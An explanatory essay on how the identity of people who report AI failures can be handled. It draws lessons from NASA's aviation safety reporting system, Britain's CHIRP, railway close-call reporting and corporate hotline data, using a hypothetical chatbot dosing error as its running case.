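# Named and anonymous reporting of AI failures

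## Four ways to handle a reporter's identity

People who notice that an AI system has done harm, or could, may report it to the company that built it, a government agency, a public database of AI failures or a journalist. Developers need such reports because testing before release misses faults and much of the harm happens where they cannot see it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) sorts reporting to outside bodies into three kinds: mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public and watchdogs. Mandatory reporting is spreading. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU AI Act sets deadlines of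 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. A company that is legally required to report can hardly do so anonymously, but individuals often can, and giving their names may harm them.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. When a parent types a child's weight in pounds, the chatbot sometimes treats the number as kilograms and calculates more than double the correct dose. Four people discover the error.

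An employee sees an AI failure in an internal test log, next to a message from a manager who decided to launch anyway. If she signs a report, she may lose her job and struggle to find another. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found retaliation in 57 to 67% of the cases and career damage in 43 to 57% (the ranges allow for missing information). Beri and Baker warn that famous cases are not typical, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

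A contracted red-teamer, hired to test the system by trying to make it fail, finds the same fault and worries about getting her next contract. An outside researcher finds it by sending thousands of questions to the public product. The terms of use may forbid this, and the company could close his account or sue him. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI providers offer such researchers legal safe harbors, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. The fourth reporter is a parent who thought the dose looked wrong and checked the bottle. The company has little power over her, but her report includes her child's weight and illness, and she may not want those beside her name in a public database.

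The four reporters also know different things. The parent can describe one conversation, while the researcher and the tester can show how often the fault occurs. Only the employee can show that the company knew about it, and she has the most to lose by giving her name.

### Who knows the name

The simplest way to tell the possible arrangements apart is to ask who knows the author's identity.

| Arrangement | The public | The organisation reported on | The recipient |
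|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | No | No | Yes |
| Pseudonymous | Handle only | Handle only | Handle, sometimes also the legal name |
| Anonymous | No | No | No |

In a named report, the author's legal identity is public or at least known to the organisation at fault. A confidential report goes to a recipient who knows the author's identity and promises not to share it. A pseudonymous report carries a lasting handle, which lets its author build a track record without revealing a legal name. With an anonymous report, even the recipient doesn't know who wrote it.

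The second and third columns can refer to the same organisation. If the employee writes to her own company, the recipient is also the organisation reported on, and her report is confidential only if the people who open it keep her name from the managers it concerns.

People often confuse "confidential" and "anonymous", including those who run or study reporting systems. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes the identities of those who report to its aviation system as "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous", meaning that NASA knows the name at first and later removes it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide reports into open, confidential and "anonymous (or de-identified)", and define the last as a report whose author nobody else knows. But de-identification means removing the details that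 point to a person, and a recipient can do that to a report whose author it knew. Their division also leaves out the lasting handle. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 58.6% of the nurses surveyed endorsed "anonymous or confidential reporting" as something that would help them report. The survey treats the two as one item, so it doesn't show which the nurses wanted.

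With confidential reporting, the recipient knows who the reporter is and can go back with questions (callback), but the reporter has to trust the recipient to keep their identity secret. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a hospital team that chose confidentiality and refused anonymous reports. The team reasoned that an investigator who needed more detail about an anonymous report would have nobody to ask. They also believed that offering anonymity might suggest to staff that reports lead to punishment. This second reason is a hunch about how staff think, and the literature they cite to support it had recommended allowing anonymous reports.

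Neither arrangement hides a reporter completely. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) considers an employee who reports in confidence to an independent auditor. If the auditor investigates her employer soon afterwards, the timing alone may point to her, even though the channel has leaked nothing. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, raises the same problem for anonymous reports, since the first enquiries may be enough to identify the reporter. In the chatbot case, the report's content could also identify her. If five people saw the manager's message, an unsigned report that quotes it leaves the company with five suspects.

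### What a name is for

Recipients have several reasons to want a name, and few of them require that the public should see it.

One is credibility, which matters more when the recipient can't check the claim without the author. Anyone can test the chatbot by typing in a weight in pounds, so the researcher's identity adds little. But readers of the manager's message will want to know that the person reporting it was in a position to see it. She doesn't need to be named publicly for that if the recipient knows who she is and vouches for her. A public name is worth its drawbacks mainly when the audience is the public or a legislature and has to judge a stranger's word. A pseudonym with a record of sound reports can provide some of the same credibility.

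Callback requires a way to reach the reporter, but not the reporter's name. An online mailbox that both sides can open would be enough, as long as the reporter returns to it. Callback matters for AI systems because one model reaches users in many forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a repair depends on knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the forms ask only for the model or leave the other details to free text, so a recipient will often have to ask for them.

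Names also discourage false and worthless reports. People are less likely to lie if they expect to be punished for it, and senders of bulk junk may not bother with a form that checks identity. Such reports can overwhelm a small team, as happened to the volunteers who maintain the data-transfer tool curl. Here too, the useful part is the consequence for the sender, such as publicity or the loss of an account that took years to build. Sincere mistakes are harder to deter, since the people who make them think they are right and will often sign gladly.

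A reporter's choice of identity also affects credit and pay. Researchers can build a reputation under a handle, but those who want a finding to count towards an academic job must publicly attach their legal name to it. Payment has to reach the reporter, but it can go through an intermediary. Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers receive a share of any penalty and be free to tip anonymously with a lawyer's help, and the two proposals are compatible.

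The last job is to make the reporter answerable. If the employee had invented the manager's message, the manager would have a fair complaint against her. He could get redress only if someone with the power to impose consequences, such as the recipient or a court, could find out who she is. A handle is weak here because its owner can abandon it and create another, and making her name public is more than this purpose requires.

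### Learning and accountability

How much weight each of these jobs carries depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices:

- its policy goal
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how close the event came to harm
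- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

The first choice in designing a reporting system is its aim, which shapes the later choices. The aim can be *learning*, so that developers and others change their products and habits and the same harm does not recur, or *accountability*, holding someone responsible for harm through penalties or compulsory corrections. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both are rare because the two aims tend to require conflicting designs. For example, companies will report few of their errors to a regulator that fines them for what they report. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each aim.

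Wei and Heim's advice on anonymity depends on who is reporting as well as on whether the system is meant for learning or accountability. They think anonymity can suit accountability when the reporter is outside the chain of responsibility, such as a member of the public or a third party. When workers report events they were involved in, a learning system can be confidential or even open, provided it gives them extra protection. But Wei and Heim also caution that anonymous reports may hinder accountability, because such reports can be less reliable and may make a follow-up investigation impossible.

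These positions are compatible because the importance of a reporter's identity depends on how much evidence the report provides. An unsigned tip that tells an inspector which test log to demand can lead to a penalty, because the log is the proof. An unsigned claim that the manager said something in a corridor will probably lead to no action. To learn from a report, the chatbot's developer needs to know which phrasings trigger the error and why its own tests missed it. Once the developer has asked its follow-up questions, it no longer needs the reporter's name.

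Wei and Heim left whistleblowing out of their study, so applying their framework to the employee extends it beyond the systems they examined. They also had little earlier work to build on, since 21 of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that they coded did not discuss the reporter's anonymity.

The fourth choice on the list, closeness to harm, needs some vocabulary. The mix-up of pounds and kilograms is a *flaw*, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a *hazard*. The parent who checked the bottle had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If another parent gives the double dose and the child falls ill, that is an *incident*. Sidhu and colleagues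 note that the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too, but the narrower sense, which requires actual harm, loss or policy violation, is more useful for comparing reporters. Users run into incidents and near misses, while flaws that have not yet hurt anyone are found mostly through testing. The people who report those flaws are therefore more often red-teamers and researchers, who could lose contracts and accounts.

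### When a rule requiring names pays

A simple model shows what a demand for names does to the flow of reports. A person reports if

B > e + (p × r × L)

Here B is the benefit the person expects from reporting, measured in whatever matters to them, and e is the effort. The rest is the expected punishment, where p is the chance that someone identifies the reporter, r is the chance of retaliation if that happens, and L is the loss the retaliation would cause. A representative of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, listed influences on reporting that map well onto these terms, including perceived fairness, confidence in confidentiality, belief that the report leads to learning, and how the effort compares with the benefit.

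Requiring reporters to sign mainly raises p, the chance that they are exposed. As an invented example, suppose the employee's B is 30, e is 5 and L is 100, all in arbitrary points, and r is 0.6. If she can report anonymously and puts p at 5%, her expected burden is 5 + (0.05 × 0.6 × 100) = 8. This is less than B, so she reports. If she must sign a report that her employer will see, p is 1 and the burden rises to 65, so she keeps quiet. The rule barely changes the result for the parent, because her L is close to zero.

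The recipient's side is also short. From N reports it gains

N(qV − c)

where q is the share that are valid, V the average value of a valid report and c the cost of reading one. The last term grows in importance as reports become easier to produce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes that AI agents themselves should file incident reports, lists a filter against floods of spurious ones among the things such a system would need.

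Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot's regulator receives 100 reports when names are optional. Eighty are junk. Sixteen are valid reports from users, each worth 10 hours of staff time, and four are valid reports from employees, each worth 200 hours. Reading each report takes one hour. The valid share is 0.2, the average valid report is worth 48 hours, and the net gain is 100 × (0.2 × 48 − 1) = 860 hours.

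The regulator then requires reporters to give names that the company will see. Junk falls from 80 reports to 24 and all sixteen users keep reporting, but the four employees stop. The valid share doubles to 0.4, but the net gain drops to 40 × (0.4 × 10 − 1) = 120 hours, because the regulator saves 60 hours of reading and loses reports worth 800 hours. Anyone who judged the channel by its valid share would therefore mistake the rule for a success. Callback might recover some of the loss, since a signed report is easier to follow up, but it would have to raise the value of each remaining valid report from 10 hours to more than 56 to make up all of it.

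Other numbers reverse the result. Suppose 2,000 reports arrive, with the same twenty valid ones among them. With names optional, the regulator loses 1,040 hours. If requiring names still cuts the pile to the same 40 reports, the regulator gains 120 hours and should adopt the rule. In this example, requiring names is the better choice once it keeps out more than 800 reports. It is also better without a flood of reports if employees never use the channel. Without the four employee reports, the original hundred would yield a gain of 64 hours with names optional and 120 with names required.

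| Invented case | N | q | V | Net gain (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names optional | 100 | 0.20 | 48 | 860 |
| Names required, employees leave | 40 | 0.40 | 10 | 120 |
| Names optional, flood of junk | 2,000 | 0.01 | 48 | −1,040 |
| Names optional, users only | 96 | 0.17 | 10 | 64 |
| Names required but kept confidential, employees stay | 44 | 0.45 | 48 | 916 |

The last row has the best result. The regulator requires a name but keeps it from the company, which deters junk senders as before, and employees still report because they think exposure is unlikely. At a 10% chance of exposure, the employee's expected loss is 11 points, well under her 30. But her decision depends on her own estimate of that chance, not on the regulator's good intentions. If she puts it above about 42%, she doesn't report, and the regulator is back to 120 hours.

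## Aviation safety reports: NASA takes the name, then returns it

American aviation has had a confidential reporting channel since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) about hazards and mistakes, often their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes them, helps pay for the system but does not learn who wrote the reports. NASA receives the reports with the reporters' names, and returns the names to the reporters once its analysts have no more questions.

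### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators then learned that another airline's crew had misread the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain.

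That crew flew for United. They discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about the report. According to NASA, nobody had a way to pass the warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, was more critical of the FAA in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. She said that United had told the FAA about the confusing wording, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

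The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. According to Connell, it received no reports in six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law review history, traces distrust of the FAA to an earlier study of near mid-air collisions. People who had supplied data for that study believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted it. The new programme also asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else had to receive the reports.

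NASA already employed researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish anyone. The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA also asked the main aviation associations for support. They agreed to recommend the system to their members after winning some changes, including that the database would omit airline names and aircraft makes and models. ASRS soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, though its designers had expected 2,000.

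The change of recipient may not explain all of this. Connell recalls that James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, was also insisting on a much stronger promise of immunity. The recipient and the promise changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from this history how much each contributed.

### What happens to one report

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends 500 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. She fills in the ASRS form, probably online, since over 99% of reports now arrive electronically. She enters her name, address and telephone number on a part of the form called the identification strip. In the rest, she gives the circumstances and describes what happened.

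According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days to decide how urgent it is and how much work it deserves. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone her. Eisenbraun gives figures from 1979, when about 16% of reports needed a call and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters, so roughly one report in nine led to a follow-up conversation.

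After the analysis, NASA sends the pilot the stamped strip and keeps no copy. The analyst deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or anyone she mentions, and replaces airport names with "ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original, on paper and in electronic form, which leaves the pilot's strip as the only record that connects her to the report.

Most reports get only a broad classification. According to Connell, about 7% reach the public online database. When several people describe the same event, analysts combine their reports into one record. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing pavement markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X in a clearer position. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

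ASRS can't order anyone to act on an alert, and it doesn't check whether they have. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* presents this restraint as part of the design, because people might stop reporting if they thought ASRS was taking sides.

### Accidents and crimes travel with the name attached

Confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports containing information about a crime to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The FAA receives both. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the scheme, states that NASA does not de-identify these reports before passing them on. The reporting form warns people not to use it for crimes or accidents.

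ASRS is therefore a channel for hazards and near misses. Pilots can usually tell whether they have had an accident, so they know whether a report belongs there. With AI, this would be harder to tell. An engineer who finds the medicines chatbot's dosing error may not know whether it has already harmed a child. If a confidential channel for AI copied the aviation rule, he could lose its protection because of harm he had no way of knowing about when he wrote his report.

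### Why a pilot wants the receipt

The FAA gives reporters two protections. First, it has promised not to seek reports from NASA, and a federal regulation bars it from using them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. This is enough to protect a pilot whose mistake nobody else noticed.

But a controller may have seen the same mistake on radar and told the FAA, which can then investigate on the controller's evidence. Here the second protection, the waiver of penalty, matters. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate (her licence) if she meets all of these conditions:

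- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under a section of the aviation statute (49 U.S.C. § 44709) that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of the aviation statute or the rules made under it in the five years before the event.
- She proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

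The waiver is less secure than the ban because it rests on a circular that, according to its own text, has no force of law. It is also hard to use twice, because a violation finding presumably counts against the pilot for the next five years even if the FAA waives the penalty. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

The burden of proof in the last condition dates from a dispute in 1979. Until then, a timely report from anyone protected everybody involved in the incident, and the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether such a report existed. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to abolish this immunity. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The FAA counted 116 cases against airline pilots that the immunity had blocked in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed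 324. Defenders of the reporting system replied that its managers had checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found matching reports for only 175.

After a congressional hearing and protests from pilots and controllers, the FAA settled for a narrower immunity, which now covers only people who can prove they filed a report. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) describes pilots who wrote that they were reporting for themselves and the first officer, though only the person whose name was on the strip could claim immunity.

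A name usually adds to the cost of reporting, but here it buys something. In the previous section's model of who reports, the waiver adds a term on the side of the benefit:

B + (d × F) > e + (p × r × L)

Here d is the chance that the FAA hears of the violation from someone else, and F is the penalty that the receipt would cancel. Suppose the pilot doesn't care much about helping others, so B is 3, and filling in the form takes 5 points of effort. She puts d at 20% and F, a suspension, at 50 points, so the receipt is worth 10. If she trusts NASA, the expected punishment is close to zero, and she files because 13 is more than 5. Without a name on the form, she would have no receipt, the left side would be 3, and she wouldn't file.

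Self-protection doesn't explain all the reports, though. Connell said about 42% of them have nothing to do with infractions. Some of those reporters may have filed in case they had unknowingly broken a rule, as Bond complained, but many must have had other reasons.

The receipt also lets the pilot decide whether to disclose her report. If the FAA never opens a case, she never has to show the strip to anyone. If it does, the FAA already knows who she is, so showing the strip does her little harm.

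### Leaving the strip blank

It seems possible to send ASRS a report without a name. The FAA's circular invites reports from aviation workers "or any other person" and does not require a name. The form that NASA (2021) reproduces asks people to complete the strip "to ensure return", which implies that reporters who leave it blank may not get it back. AOPA's *Safety reports by drone pilots encouraged* also says that NASA mails the strip back if the reporter gave an address. However, none of these documents encourages unsigned reports.

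A pilot who may have broken a rule seems to lose more than she gains by reporting anonymously. She would not have to trust NASA with her name for the short time it holds the strip, but she would lose the callback and the receipt, and without the receipt she could not realistically claim the waiver.

The US Air Force runs a confidential programme that lets people leave out their contact details if the event caused no injury or damage. About a third of its reports are anonymous, according to The Mobility Forum's *Risk Management* (2020), which takes this as a sign that not everyone is comfortable giving their details. That is a reasonable guess, although some airmen may have skipped the box because it was optional. The figure also doesn't show how many of them would have stayed silent if the Air Force had required a name.

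### How much the numbers show

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports. NASA wrote in April 2026 that monthly intake generally exceeds 10,000, though ASRS received 8,846 in February 2026.

Most of these reports reach NASA through airlines. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, estimates that the agency will receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines will forward 107,100 of them, or 85%, from their own reporting programmes, and people will send the other 18,900 directly, a little under 1,600 a month. The total is good evidence that aviation workers report a great deal, but weaker evidence of how many trust NASA in particular, because most wrote to their employer's programme first. Those programmes generally operate under an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and offer a limited immunity of their own.

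The FAA's circular states that there has been "no breach" of confidentiality under NASA's management. This assurance comes from the agencies responsible for the system, and they would not count a case in which colleagues guessed a reporter's identity from her published story. The claim is still believable, because pilots' unions have good reason to publicise a leak and NASA destroys the records that a thief or a court would want.

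The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 18 times as many reports as mechanics did, but that doesn't mean they made 18 times as many mistakes. A rise in reports can reflect more danger, more trust, or one more airline forwarding its files. Similarly, an AI developer who received 50 reports about one model and 5 about another couldn't conclude from those counts alone that the first model failed more often.

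No one can say how many crashes ASRS has prevented. In 1979 the FAA's regional directors all said they had learned nothing significant from it, while pilots and controllers said it had clear benefits. Its backers can point to rules that its reports helped shape, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps crews from unnecessary distractions during critical parts of a flight. The processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report, so ASRS would not have to prevent much harm to be worth the money.

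### Britain, the EU and the railways

Britain's CHIRP, which dates from 1982, is stricter about names. Its *Aviation Programme* does not normally accept anonymous reports, "because they cannot be validated". It passes a concern to outside bodies only if the reporter agrees, and then without identifying details. CHIRP's maritime branch has the same policy on anonymous reports and permanently deletes a reporter's personal details when its investigation ends.

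CHIRP also serves people ASRS was not built for. It invites reports from those who fear retribution from their organisation, or who tried the official channel without success. It can take up a single complaint with an airline or the regulator on the reporter's behalf. If it brings a company a false report, the company will be less willing to listen next time. Validation therefore matters more for CHIRP than for NASA, which mostly looks for patterns and sends alerts for others to evaluate.

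The EU relies more on mandatory reporting. Its Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff to report significant safety occurrences within 72 hours, usually through their employer, so the employer will often know who reported. It also requires voluntary reporting channels. The regulation limits who may see personal details, keeps them out of official databases and bars employers from penalising people for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Outside criminal law, member states may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they learned of *only* through the report. By contrast, an American pilot with a receipt can avoid the penalty even when the FAA learned of the mistake from somebody else.

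American railways have made the most direct attempt to copy ASRS, with less encouraging results. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) began as a pilot in 2007. NASA again receives the reports and issues an identification strip, and a peer review team of managers, union representatives and federal inspectors studies the de-identified reports. The important difference is that each railroad itself has to sign an agreement not to discipline employees, within certain limits, for the close calls they report.

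*Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railroads took part in the system. The railroads outside it employed about 77% of the eligible workers. Those that the GAO interviewed said they had similar systems of their own or worried about the programme's confidentiality. In March 2023 all the largest freight railroads committed to joining. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated in August 2026, lists 21 participants, but Norfolk Southern, which has a pilot, is the only one of the largest freight railroads among them. *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* reports that a bill from February 2026 would require the largest railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years.

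Even after a railroad joins, its employees may not trust the program. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) followed a pilot program at three terminals of one large freight railroad. Members of the review teams said that employees doubted the program's confidentiality and its protection from discipline, and that reports often lacked the detail needed for easy analysis. They suspected that the planned length of 12 months contributed to these problems, since the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. This evidence is second-hand, because the evaluators spoke to the review teams and safety managers and not to the workforce at large. But the explanation makes sense, because the workers had the same neutral host and the same kind of receipt as aircraft pilots but lacked the pilots' decades of seeing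 colleagues report and keep their jobs.

In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration strengthened one part of the protection. Its *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) bars a railroad from suspending or revoking an engineer's or conductor's certificate over a close call that both NASA and the review team have accepted. An employee who faces such action shows the strip, and the case stops while the team confirms the report. The exclusions are wider than in aviation and include any injury, a release of hazardous material and the forbidden use of a personal phone.

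### What AI reporting would have to replace

The waiver works because the FAA controls the penalty and can promise not to impose it. An engineer who wrote the chatbot's faulty weight conversion has no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend. He fears dismissal, and except where employment law forbids it, only his employer can promise not to dismiss him. C3RS is a closer model for him than ASRS, but its record suggests that most companies will not volunteer. An outside researcher's testing account is something like a licence, and an AI company could agree to restore suspended accounts to people who show a dated receipt from a neutral body.

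Even a perfect copy of ASRS would do little for the employee who found the manager's message. In slides from 2017, NASA states that ASRS is not a system for whistleblowing, accountability or enforcement. It collects reports of unintentional mistakes. Her report concerns someone else's deliberate decision, and an analyst who removed every detail that could identify the manager or the company would remove most of its substance. CHIRP is closer to what she needs because it can take up an individual's concern.

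Unions encouraged people to use ASRS and also defended its terms. They refused to accept the FAA as the recipient of reports, and when Bond tried to withdraw the immunity, they were among those who opposed him before Congress. An AI reporting channel would need someone to defend its terms if its host or sponsor later weakened them, though that may not have to be a union. When rail unions asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require their signature on every C3RS agreement, it declined, pointing to railroads that run the programme with unrepresented staff, but it agreed that union involvement builds trust.

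NASA was also well suited to host the system because it knew the subject, had no enforcement role and was trusted by the people it wanted to hear from. It staffs ASRS with retired controllers and mechanics and with active and retired pilots, and forbids its analysts to hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. AI is a younger field with fewer retired experts, and many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them or hope to.

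An AI host would also have more to protect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It recommends collecting message histories and execution logs where available, and notes the danger that reports will leak or that attackers will target the reporting system. NASA can limit the damage from a leak by returning the strip and blanking out an airport. A long log is much harder to anonymize, since a file path or a turn of phrase may identify its author.

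The 1976 bargain would also be difficult to repeat for AI reports. A warning about the approach to Dulles was just as useful without the airline's name. But a chatbot's developer needs the model and version to fix a failure, and in a company's internal test log, those details may narrow the source to a team of six people.

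## Company hotlines and hospitals: how anonymous reports fare

Aviation offers little evidence about anonymous reports, because a pilot who wants NASA's receipt has to give a name. Company hotlines offer more, because people reporting theft, harassment, fraud or safety problems can usually choose whether to give their names. Someone at the company then investigates and records a verdict, so researchers can compare how named and anonymous reports turn out.

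The largest set of results comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 client organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, gives a figure of 56% for its own cases.

Although the typical organisation gets most of its reports anonymously, most reports in NAVEX's database are named. The median counts a firm with ten reports the same as a retailer with ten thousand. Weighting NAVEX's anonymity rate for each type of complaint by the number of complaints gives an overall rate of only about 28%. Large organisations tend to have lower anonymity rates, and many clients also log complaints made in person, which are almost never anonymous.

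Again at the median organisation, investigators confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. These substantiation rates include reports that were only partly correct. NAVEX sells the means of making anonymous reports, so it has an interest in showing that they are worth having, but the 16-point gap is unfavourable to them.

Anonymous reports still produce many confirmed cases, even though only about a third are substantiated. Suppose a typical organisation reaches a verdict on 100 reports, 55 of them anonymous. At NAVEX's rates, it would confirm about 19 of the anonymous reports and 22 of the named ones. If it stopped accepting anonymous reports and none of those people reported under their own names, its substantiation rate would rise from 41% to 50%, but it would lose nearly half of its confirmed cases.

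### Reports that never get a verdict

NAVEX excludes reports closed for "insufficient information" from its calculation. This probably makes anonymous reports look better, because an investigator who needs one more fact may have nobody to ask. Suppose a company receives 100 reports of each kind, and 10 of the named and 40 of the anonymous ones lack enough information to judge. At NAVEX's rates, the company would confirm 45 named reports and 20 anonymous ones. The gap in confirmation rates across all the reports is then 25 percentage points instead of 16.

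Most hotlines let anonymous reporters log back in to read and answer questions. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 31% of anonymous reports led to at least one return visit in 2025, up from 26% the year before but below the 2019 peak of 36%. The 31% figure overstates how often investigators get answers, because NAVEX counts any return, including visits by people who only wanted to see whether anything had happened. However, some reports are clear enough that investigators don't need to ask anything.

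NASA's analysts did better when they telephoned reporters, though they called only when they had a question. Following up through a mailbox depends on the reporter remembering to check it.

### The channel may explain much of the gap

NAVEX also breaks its results down by how the report arrived.

| Channel | Share of all reports | Anonymous (median) | Substantiated (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | 25% | 50% | 33% |
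| Web form | 34% | 71% | 39% |
| Other, such as in person or by email | 41% | 3% | 60% |

Anonymity does not seem to be the main reason that reports fail. Web reports do better than telephone reports, although many more of them are anonymous. Customers, suppliers and other outsiders are less likely than employees to report anonymously (45% against 58%), yet investigators confirm a smaller share of their reports (33% against 43%). Employees can see more of what goes on inside a company, and that seems to matter more than whether they give their names.

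A rough calculation shows that the channel could explain most of the 16-point gap NAVEX found between named and anonymous reports. If a name made no difference within each channel, investigators would confirm 39% of web reports whether or not they were signed, and the same would hold for every other channel at its own rate. Named reports would still be confirmed more often overall, because most of them arrive through the "other" channels, where the rate is 60%. With the figures in the table, investigators would confirm about 51% of named reports and 38% of anonymous ones, a gap of 13 points.

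The calculation shows that the raw gap is compatible with either a small or a large effect of anonymity. It doesn't prove that names are irrelevant, because it treats medians as if they were totals, and the high rate for in-person reports may itself come from knowing the reporter. An investigator can ask a colleague who walks into the office to explain what she saw. A manager may also log only the conversations that already sounded convincing.

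### Who chooses to leave out their name

People who report anonymously differ from those who give their names, and they report different kinds of misconduct. Among NAVEX's clients, 54% of human rights complaints and 41% of bribery complaints were anonymous, compared with only 8% of data privacy complaints and 7% of reports of an imminent threat. Investigators confirmed 38% of all human rights complaints and 40% of all bribery complaints, but 74% of data privacy complaints and 83% of imminent threat reports. Bribery is hard to prove, whoever reports it, because both sides hide it, and it is dangerous to report if the person taking the bribe is your boss. The danger leads people to withhold their names and the secrecy makes the reports harder to confirm, so anonymous reports would be confirmed less often even if investigators treated every report the same way.

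Weak evidence can also lead people to report anonymously. Someone with a copy of a forged invoice may be willing to put their name to an accusation, while someone who has only noticed a colleague's new car may not.

An invented example shows why this matters for a rule requiring names. Suppose 200 people report misconduct, 100 with documents and 100 with only suspicions. Investigators confirm 60% of the reports backed by documents and 20% of the rest. If 75 of the people with documents sign their reports, but only 25 of those with suspicions do, investigators will confirm 50% of the named reports and 30% of the anonymous ones, even though signing a report has no effect on whether it is confirmed.

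Now the company requires names. The result depends on which of the anonymous reporters stop reporting.

| Invented case | Reports | Confirmed | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names optional | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Names required, everyone signs | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Names required, the 25 with documents leave | 175 | 65 | 37% |
| Names required, the 75 with suspicions leave | 125 | 65 | 52% |
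| Names required, all 100 leave | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The rule could raise the rate to 50%, as a manager who saw the original gap of 20 points might expect, but it could also leave the rate unchanged or lower it. The company loses the same number of confirmed cases in the third and fourth rows, but in the fourth it has 75 fewer reports to read, which could be a reasonable trade if the lost cases are minor. They may not be, since people have the most reason to stay anonymous when the accusation is serious.

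The employee who found the manager's message about the medicines chatbot belongs with the 25 because she has a document and a good reason not to sign her report. An AI company that judged her report only by its average anonymous report would underestimate it.

### Do investigators try less hard?

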